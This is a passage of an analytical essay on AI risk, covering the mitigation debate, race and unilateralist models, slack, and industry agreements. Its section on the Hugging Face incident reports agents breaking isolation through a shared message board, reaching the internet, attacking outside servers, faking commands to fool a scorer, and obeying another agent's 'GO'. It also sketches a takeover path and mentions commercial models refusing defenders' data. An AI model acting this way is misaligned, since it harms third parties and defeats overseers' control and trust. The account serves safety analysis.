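Mitigators reject the "getting worse" premise. They argue that even if a failure is bound to happen, its damage could be contained. Cappelen and colleagues reply that repairing damage also takes precision. Anyone can make a ripple in a pond by throwing in a rock, but cancelling the ripple requires many exact movements, and deaths can't be reversed at all. They add that mitigation may make the timing of failures less predictable, which raises the average damage if damage grows at an increasing rate. For example, if damage grows with the square of the time in years, a failure in year five causes 25 units of damage, while an even chance of a failure in year two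 or year eight causes 34 on average.

They concede, though, that handles fixed to the rock would make a fall less likely and give a falling climber something to grab, so climbing higher with handles could be a great idea. A company that can quickly shut down all its AI agents has something like those handles.

Holists say that people should judge a safety measure by all its consequences, not just by its effect on the first failure. Some think the benefits of AI outweigh even a final catastrophe, a view Cappelen and colleagues consider a dangerous gamble. Others point out that preventing a small disaster is worthwhile even if a large one is coming anyway. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and only the village can be saved. Saving it means that the first successful attack will be the larger one on the town, but it is still right to save it. Cappelen and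 colleagues accept this example but deny that anyone can be that sure about the future of AI.

The most important holist reply here is that people learn from failure. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if giving a climber chalk is wrong for one climb, it is wrong for every climb. This overlooks that a climber who falls has to start again from the ground, while developers still have their models, chips and knowledge after an AI accident and can resume from about where they were. An early accident therefore prevents a worse one only if developers learn from it and stop or change what they do, and Cappelen and colleagues doubt that such learning will happen.

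The argument also depends heavily on failure being certain. Suppose that without a safety measure AI is sure to fail and kill 10,000 people, and that with the measure any failure would come later and kill 50,000. If the later failure is also certain, the measure leads to 40,000 more deaths. If the measure reduces the chance of failure to 10%, expected deaths fall to 5,000, and people should adopt it. Expected deaths are the same with or without the measure when the chance of the later failure is 20%. If that failure would kill a million people, the break-even chance is only 1%, so the argument still has some force without certainty if the damage grows quickly enough.

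Cappelen and colleagues offer a "non-deterministic" version, but it relaxes only the assumptions about how bad a failure would be and how much safety measures would delay it. It still assumes that a failure will occur. That is plausible if the danger never ends, as on an endless climb. But if the danger is temporary, we may well get through it without a failure, and safety measures that make failure less likely are worth having, as chalk is for a climber heading for a ledge.

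### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing how well several models could attack software, with some safeguards turned off to measure their full ability (OpenAI, 2026). It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software service, reached the internet through it, and looked for help with their tests.

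Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that about 1,200 agents communicated and 700 of them worked together on the attack. They already had a way to get the answers, but believed that an automated scorer would check how they got them. Most of the attackers were trying to learn how to fool the scorer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its scorer made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores.

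| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 4–5 July | Agents overload the shared service, and security staff begin repairs |
| 8 July | Agents restore their message board and regain internet access |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
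| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose AI is responsible |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and says so publicly |

OpenAI therefore had its first signs more than seven weeks before the alert that led it to the cause. The leaders who dealt with the outage in early July didn't know about the message board or understand its importance. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI discovered it was responsible when it asked for some credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been.

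Hugging Face noticed the intrusion sooner, which its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits to AI tools that sort its security alerts. Staff removed the agents' access, rebuilt the affected machines and used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. They first tried commercial AI models, but these refused to process the attack data because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so staff ran a freely available model on the company's own computers. The failure was serious but easily survivable. Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but found no tampering with its public models, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

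Parts of the incident support Yudkowsky. He warned in 2022 that a problem might return after a first patch suppressed it, and the agents rebuilt their message board within days of the July repairs. He also warned that an AI's visible behaviour can mislead. Cotra's team found that in about 7% of the transcripts they studied, an agent pretended to run one command while running another. The agents meant to deceive the scorer, but the same trick could deceive a person reading the transcript.

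Other parts support Christiano. The agents misbehaved long before they could take over the world, and much of their planning was visible in their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI could then identify causes it knew how to work on. Training had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, and the agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks. The 898 test tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents also trusted one another too readily. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another wrote "GO". Some agents refused to take part at all.

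The incident provides little evidence about whether good behaviour in weak systems carries over to strong ones, because the agents were trying to pass a test and none of them had a realistic opportunity to seize power. It does show that at least one warning shot can come before superintelligence.

The warning also led to action. OpenAI locked away the research model most responsible and paused some of its training. It began to require monitoring of the chain of thought whenever models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, use tools in training or tests. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Hugging Face changed its own alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. (The intruder had spread through its systems over a weekend.)

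OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it had improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how they would handle a new kind of misbehaviour.

Some people wanted a much stronger response. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta asking them to pause AI development, as their companies had promised to do if the dangers outgrew the safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the letter in *The Pacing of the Frontier* and observes that OpenAI was slowing down but had no interest in an extended pause. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, still intended to release the Astra model soon, although the company's largest planned training run remained on hold in late August.

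Whether OpenAI learned enough is also in dispute. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked the outside investigators to examine only 7 to 13 July. That excluded the signs OpenAI missed in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own research systems. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes the company for treating the problem as mostly prosaic. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers investigate the worst of them, or at least review the findings. The investigations would cover what motivated the agents and how training produced those motives.

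Cotra calls the attack a major warning shot and fears it may be the last clear one. Compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, it feels to her more than halfway to an AI takeover, though several large steps remain. Agents would have to maintain a hidden foothold inside an AI company, bring newer models over to their side and gradually gain control of systems that governments depend on. In late August, she expected that leading agents would probably be capable of the first step within six months. People could still interrupt the later steps, but only if they noticed them, and she thinks the July agents could easily have hidden their activity better if they had been trying to fool human investigators.

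## How much time there is to correct mistakes

A warning helps only if people have time to act on it. OpenAI took more than seven weeks to follow up on the first signs of the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, a delay that was tolerable because the agents did little permanent damage. In seven weeks of an intelligence explosion, a much more capable generation of models might replace the one that misbehaved.

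### Slack

Slack, the time a developer has to spare, equals its lead over the nearest rival, plus any time gained by agreement or delay, minus the extra time that safe development takes. A developer with positive slack can finish its safety work before anyone catches up, but one with negative slack has to cut that work short or let a rival, possibly a less careful one, go first.

The table shows the slack implied by Amodei's figures, as StanislavKrym quotes them. These put a few months (taken here as three) between American companies, and 6 to 12 months between those companies and their Chinese rivals. The table assumes that nobody gains extra time.

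| Who slows down | Lead | Slack if safety needs 6 more months | Slack if safety needs 3 more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One American company | 3 months | −3 months | −33 months |
| All American companies together | 6 to 12 months | 0 to +6 months | −30 to −24 months |

If the safety work takes six months, the American companies can make time for it by slowing down together, without China's help. If it takes three years, they are at least two years short, and they can make up the difference only if China is slowed too. A company acting alone doesn't have enough time in either case. These estimates use leads that Amodei says companies rarely exceed, so the time available is probably shorter.

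Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, and much of his disagreement with Lifland is about how long the safety work will take. Lifland doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence, even if AI does part of the research. Nobody can measure the time needed until the research is much further along.

The time available to correct mistakes also depends on how hard people work on the problem. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. When the company moves chips from customers to safety research, new capabilities arrive on the same dates, but the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower. The starting figures are assumptions, so the model doesn't estimate the actual risk,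 but it shows how a company could increase its slack without slowing down.

A delay gives a company more time to correct mistakes only if it also slows the company's rivals. If all the companies stop for six weeks, each gains six weeks, but a company that stops alone loses six weeks of its lead. A slowdown within the United States falls in between. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that it would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to imitate and less advanced algorithms to steal.

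### How secure the American lead is

Months may be a poor measure of the United States' lead over China. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States is only a few months ahead in research but several years ahead in compute, with about nine times as much as China. A leading American company has roughly 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The speedup is smaller than the compute advantage because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. The United States could therefore give up some of its lead, match China's pace with a fraction of its own chips, and use the rest for safety and security.

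The lead is also easy to lose. Parrack notes that China could close most of the gap overnight if it could steal a finished model or copy the main research secrets, and that American companies are not on course to protect themselves against a determined state. A project that counts on a nine-month lead could end up with none, so time spent on security can protect more of the lead than it uses.

Rushing can also cause delays. Parrack observes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and suggests that the company might have progressed just as fast at a steadier pace.

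### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The table assumes that each future month will bring roughly as much progress as a month did in the past, which is no longer true at Anthropic. METR investigated the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

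The main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. METR found that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judges that overall the pace of progress has roughly doubled, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

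The result covers only well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely performance on these tracks wider abilities. Anthropic's models are also approaching the maximum score on many of the tests, which makes further progress harder to measure. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4. METR suggests this may be because the earlier figures for Anthropic are too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than other companies do.

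Outsiders can't check much of the argument. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material is key intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast algorithms are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than METR would like.

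The cause of the speed-up is less certain than the speed-up itself. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Tadepalli objects in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) that METR's estimate leaves out the chips researchers use for experiments. When AI helps researchers produce more ideas, the company has a strong reason to buy more chips to test them. Tadepalli estimates that AI's share falls below 50% once those chips are counted separately. If so, limits on research compute would slow progress more than METR's figure suggests.

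The time available to correct mistakes also depends on how soon people notice an acceleration. A company that recognises months late that it has crossed a threshold has lost those months. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for the risk that AI speeds up its research dangerously. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

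### What a delay is worth

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft, and no incident had prompted the decision. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from the teams that advance its models to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026).

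Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland, using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate is small because researchers keep improving their methods during the delay, so a training run that starts in January can use better ones and make up most of the lost time.

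The 2 to 3 days are only the delay in when the capabilities arrive. Security staff still get six weeks to protect the model, and the people who moved to alignment can do useful work long after January. Because the capabilities arrive only days later, Anthropic also gives up less of its lead than a six-week delay suggests. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just reached a natural gap between training runs and would use the chips for later stages of training. Outsiders can't easily tell without an outside check on the company's compute.

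Amodei also proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a newly trained model to develop better ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland's team estimated how both versions would affect the timing of two milestones. The "Superhuman AI Researcher" matches the best people at AI research and can fully automate it. The "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" can automate nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses that team's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence.

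| Waiting period, kept up throughout | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Waiting to use a new model delays research by less than the length of the wait, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose a new model would make research 25% faster. In a 60-day wait, researchers do the work that would have taken 48 days with the new model, so they lose 12 days. If the new model would have doubled their speed, they lose 30. But every new model brings another wait, and the losses add up. This is why a repeated 14-day wait achieves more than a single six-week delay, and why it postpones later milestones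 more than earlier ones.

These estimates are very uncertain, since they are the middle values of wide ranges and depend on how strongly AI speeds up AI research. Lifland also generously assumed that the longer wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. According to AI Futures Project, a rule of this kind has a larger effect if the intelligence explosion is fast, which is the more dangerous case.

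Even so, Gould and Bostock conclude that the waiting period would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Suppose every developer, including those in China, observed the 60-day version and gained about four months. If the safety work takes six months, the American companies' slack would rise to between 4 and 10 months. If it takes three years, they would still be at least 20 months short.

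Tighter limits could gain more time. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that limiting capability research to 15% of companies' compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. They think even this would probably be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable. A year is a large gain if the necessary safety work takes six months, but a modest one if it takes three years.

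AI Futures Project argues that a month gained late in the intelligence explosion is worth more than a month gained now, because the systems will be more dangerous and also better at helping with alignment and government. A company that uses up its lead early may therefore have none left when it would be most valuable. But a company that saves all its lead for later has to recognise the right moment, and METR's finding about the early-warning threshold suggests that this could be difficult.

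### Deciding at the speed of an intelligence explosion

Extra months help only if people use them to make good decisions. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that institutions would be too slow to make them. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimate that after AI research effort matched that of all human researchers, it would still grow at least 25-fold a year. Running models more efficiently would multiply it by about 10, and adding chips would multiply it by another 2.5. They expect this growth to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade.

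If the last century were replayed ten times faster, the Cuban missile crisis would take 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

If technology speeds up but people don't think any faster and legislatures don't meet any more often, officials will have less time to understand each development and more pressure to act on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of ordinary technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. They therefore want governments to do some work in advance, such as writing rules against seizures of power and designing institutions for new problems.

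The missile crisis makes the argument look somewhat stronger than it is, because most inventions of the last century did not require a president to decide anything within days. But a few such decisions would be enough to cause serious trouble if one bad choice were impossible to recover from.

### Bottlenecks and faster safety work

Progress may not speed up that much, because researchers need to test their ideas. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect the fastest gains in fields that rely on reasoning and simulation, such as mathematics, and slower gains where experiments take time or money, such as drug development. AI research also needs experiments, which use scarce chips. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour, by people or AI, and C is the compute for experiments. With compute fixed, progress increases about 3.5 times with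 ten times the labour, and about 13 times with a hundred times the labour.

These bottlenecks did not prevent the acceleration at Anthropic. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much faster researchers must work to double overall progress. Progress comes from both more training compute and better methods, so methods alone would have to improve two to three times as fast. If finding those methods depends equally on labour and experiments, labour must speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

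Bottlenecks therefore turned a roughly tenfold gain in labour into a twofold gain in progress. It is unclear whether they will continue to slow progress this much. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as having found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. Mowshowitz also notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Forecasts for next year may also be too low or too high.

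AI can also speed up safety research and the work of government, but slack can still shrink if rivals speed up too. Suppose a developer has a nine-month lead and needs six more months for safety, which leaves three months of slack. If AI triples the speed of everyone's research, the rival closes the gap in three months and the safety work takes two, which leaves one month. But if two of the original six months were for human review and official approval, which AI can't speed up, only the other four months shrink, to about 1.3. Safety then takes about 3.3 months, and the slack is negative.

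The parts of safety work that depend on people could therefore become the most important to shorten or finish early. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest removing the bureaucratic obstacles that stop governments from using advanced AI. They think AI advisers could help a great deal, but human thinking and official schedules would still limit how quickly governments could make good decisions. Officials would also need reason to trust the advice, which depends on how well developers have aligned those advisers.

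### A window of several years

The argument in MIRI's essay *The Problem* fits best with a sudden jump to superintelligence. Critics object that it leaves out a period that could change the odds, in which AI might spend several years at about the level of skilled people in software, AI research and computer security. Everyone would know that such systems existed, and safety researchers would have plenty of capable help and could test their methods on systems close in ability to the dangerous ones. This is the basis for the estimate that three such years would make an AI takeover about three times less likely. A more cautious version expects only six months to a year in which AI is very helpful for safety work and isn't yet plotting against its developers.

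Defenders of the essay reply that a longer window does not remove the first critical try. They compare it to raising a dragon, which has to be safe the first time it is strong enough to burn down the city, whether it took a day or ten years to grow. They also doubt that companies would use the extra years to look hard for problems and wait for tested solutions.

The reply shows that some risk would remain, but a longer window could make that risk much smaller. Researchers with three years can find and fix problems that researchers with three months would miss. The weakest part of the objection is its assumption that several years will be available. In an example that AI Futures Project offers with little confidence, AI takes 1.5 years at full speed to go from fully automating coding to beating top experts at virtually every mental task. Cotra naively extrapolates that if the acceleration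 at Anthropic compounds, superintelligence will arrive within a year. If either figure is about right, people will get a three-year window only by deliberately slowing down.

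## Coordination among AI developers

Several years of careful work on AI near the human level would require developers to slow down together, but each has a reason to let others slow down first. So companies that all want AI to be safe can still build it carelessly. In two simple models of how this happens, the cause is either competition that pushes teams to cut corners or honest mistakes by developers who aren't competing.

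### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random level of skill between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of precautions, s, between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its precautions, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winning team's level of precautions.

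A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. It is easiest to work out when no team knows any team's skill, including its own. Suppose n teams all choose precautions s, and one considers reducing its precautions by a small amount δ. The cut raises its chance of winning by δ/μ, and each unit of that chance is worth e × s, the difference between winning and letting an equally careful rival win. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases the cut adds δ to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(n × e). If this value exceeds 1, every team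 takes full precautions.

If all the teams know each other's skill, the result depends on the skill gap between the best team and the runner-up. The best team can take precautions up to the gap divided by e. If it takes more, the runner-up does better by cutting its own precautions and winning. A larger lead allows more safety, as in the calculation of slack.

The table applies these rules with μ set to 1, which means a team can make up for the largest possible difference in skill by dropping all its precautions.

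| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows anyone's skill | Chance of disaster if everyone knows everyone's skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. For five teams with full enmity and no knowledge, the chance of disaster falls from 80% to 20% when μ, the importance of skill relative to risk-taking, rises from 1 to 4.

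In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, knowing more about rivals' capabilities can lead teams to take fewer precautions, a result the abstract describes as surprising. A team that knows a rival is close behind sees that it can take few precautions without being overtaken, while a team without that information has to choose for the average case. This is a reason to worry when companies publish detailed evidence of how capable their models are. But the paper's model leaves out agreements between teams. Real companies can make agreements, and they would need to know a good deal about one another to keep them.

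The percentages illustrate the incentives and don't estimate the real danger. Precautions don't always slow a company down, since rushed work can lead to failed training runs and forced pauses, as Parrack observes of OpenAI. The model also has a single race with a single winner, whereas real companies release AI systems every few months and can become more careful after a scare.

### The unilateralist's curse

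Even developers who want only what is best for everyone can go wrong if any one of them can act alone. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013) shows that if each member of such a group follows their own judgement about a step that affects them all, someone will take the step more often than is best.

For example, if each of n developers independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous training run safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 23% with 5 developers and 64% with 20. The risk rises even though no developer has become less careful, because the most optimistic one determines whether the run happens. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the similar "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth.

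Sharing evidence helps because the developers then make one decision instead of five. If their joint judgement is only as good as a single developer's, the chance of a mistake is 5%, however many developers there are. But the joint judgement could be much more accurate. If the random errors in each developer's estimate of the danger follow a bell curve and are independent, averaging five estimates reduces the chance of a wrong decision to about 0.01%. If half the variance in the errors comes from a common source, such as a flawed test that all five use, the chance falls only to 1.7%.

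A veto reduces the danger in another way, but it also blocks useful work. In the next table, five developers judge independently, and each is wrong 5% of the time in either direction.

| Who decides | A dangerous step goes ahead | A safe step is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer alone | 23% | 1 in 3.2 million |
| A majority | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Any developer can veto | 1 in 3.2 million | 23% |

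Majority rule looks best here, though a group might prefer a veto if it would accept many blocked steps to avoid one it could never undo. Both rules constrain only the developers who follow them. If four developers accept a veto and the fifth stays outside, the chance that a dangerous step goes ahead returns to about 5%, almost all from the outsider. With two outsiders, it is nearly 10%.

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage people from acting against the judgement of the group. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that history counts against the principle, and notes that their paper concedes the record doesn't clearly support it. Plenty of progress came from people who ignored a consensus. This is a good objection to a general rule of conformity, but it is weaker where a single mistake could be permanent, because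 the world can't then keep the dissenters' successes and discard their failures.

Another post, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, disputes that the unilateralist's curse affects every group of agents. Developers who understand the curse can correct for it. Suppose a step is as likely to be safe as dangerous, and each of five developers judges correctly 95% of the time. A developer who thinks the step is safe, but learns that the other four think it dangerous, should conclude that the chance that it is safe is about 1 in 6,900. This correction requires honest information about what the others think. If the other four have merely held back, perhaps because they lack the chips, their inaction is only weak evidence of danger. Competition also gives the developer who thinks the step is safe a motive to assume that the others lack the chips.

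### The race to the top

Amodei accepts that competition can lower standards, but argues that a careful company can also raise them. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Other companies can copy published safety methods, good practices attract talented staff, and published risk analyses help the public oversee the industry.

Amodei's main example is hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. He asks each of them to name that practice to the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in it. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

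In the race model, this would mean that a team regains some of the ground it loses by taking precautions. If better recruits and more customers made up for half of the lost ground, five teams with full enmity and no knowledge of one another's skill would double their precautions, and the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to 60%. If they made up for all of it, no team would have a reason to cut corners. The benefit therefore depends on how much ground teams regain. Recruits can more easily reward something they can see from outside, such as a published policy, than an expensive decision to leave a model unused.

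Amodei acknowledges a tension in the strategy, because being in front gives a company more influence but also speeds up the whole field. He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall, and says the company has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's example encourages rivals both to adopt its safety practices and to race to superintelligence. Mowshowitz calls the practices "woefully inadequate" and so considers this a bad trade, particularly since Amodei agrees that a company can have some of the same influence from second place. Mowshowitz likes the hiring effect but suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly to show they would fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead the companies they turned down.

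In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*). The signers accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. They include both safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster, so they probably don't agree on what Anthropic should do instead.

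The organisers also point to February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. This counts against the idea of a race to the top, because a promise to stop even if others carry on is the clearest example a leading company could set, and Anthropic would no longer make one. The race model may explain why. In it, a company that stops alone bears all the disadvantages of stopping, and the danger falls only if whoever takes the lead is at least as careful. Anthropic did delay a training run on its own in November, so it hasn't given up acting alone. But rivals can't plan around a decision that a company may or may not make when the time comes, as they could around a promise.

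### The staff letter

In July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development across the whole frontier. In their letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they write that the world lacks these tools and that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The letter had 1,134 signers when it appeared on 28 July, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and the published list later grew to 1,171.

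The letter asks for the option to slow down but does not ask anyone to use it yet, which probably helped it attract senior people from rival companies. The signers include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, who all help decide how fast their companies go. They signed and their companies kept racing, as the race model would predict, because agreeing about the danger doesn't change what any company gains by slowing down alone.

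Several signers added comments. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, worries that "margins for error will become increasingly small under international competitive pressures". John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, signed partly to create common knowledge that coordination may be needed, so that everyone knows this and knows that the others know it too. He would also like the companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved.

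*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September Altman told OpenAI's staff the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. He later described to employees three proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will soon find out how hard it is to pace the technology, let alone to get every frontier developer to agree on how to do it.

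### The White House Accord

The companies did reach one agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as President Trump, Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should set up four layers of control.

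1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

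The accord adds no legal requirements, although its text leaves room for later laws. Duball (2026), in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, notes that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Zuckerberg and Amodei both described it as a start, but Basu reports that Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, treated it as a finished job. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the race itself.

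If companies carry out the four layers properly, they should catch more of their own mistakes. The layers could have helped at OpenAI where, according to a New York Times report that Duball cites, staff concerns about security went unheeded for months before the Hugging Face attack. But each layer applies to one company at a time, so a company could satisfy all four and still train its next model as fast as it can because a rival is doing the same. Only the signatories' promise to meet regularly and develop common standards applies to the companies as a group.

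The accord is also modest evidence for the race to the top since, as Amodei observes, it recommends steps similar to Anthropic's promise to admit outside evaluators. But it followed a series of incidents in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta accessed systems they weren't supposed to, and those incidents may have persuaded the other companies more than Anthropic's example did.

### OpenAI's proposed limits

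On 30 November OpenAI proposed something closer to a limit on the race. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argue that people should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to themselves. They say alignment would not remove the need for this limit, because even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. Faisal (2026) quotes this passage in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

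OpenAI proposes that limits on how much smarter than people AI can get should loosen over time, as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before passing each threshold, a developer should have to demonstrate that its safeguards are good enough. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. OpenAI wants the rules to be shared so that cautious companies don't fall behind. It says it suffered "a real competitive cost" in September, when it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment.

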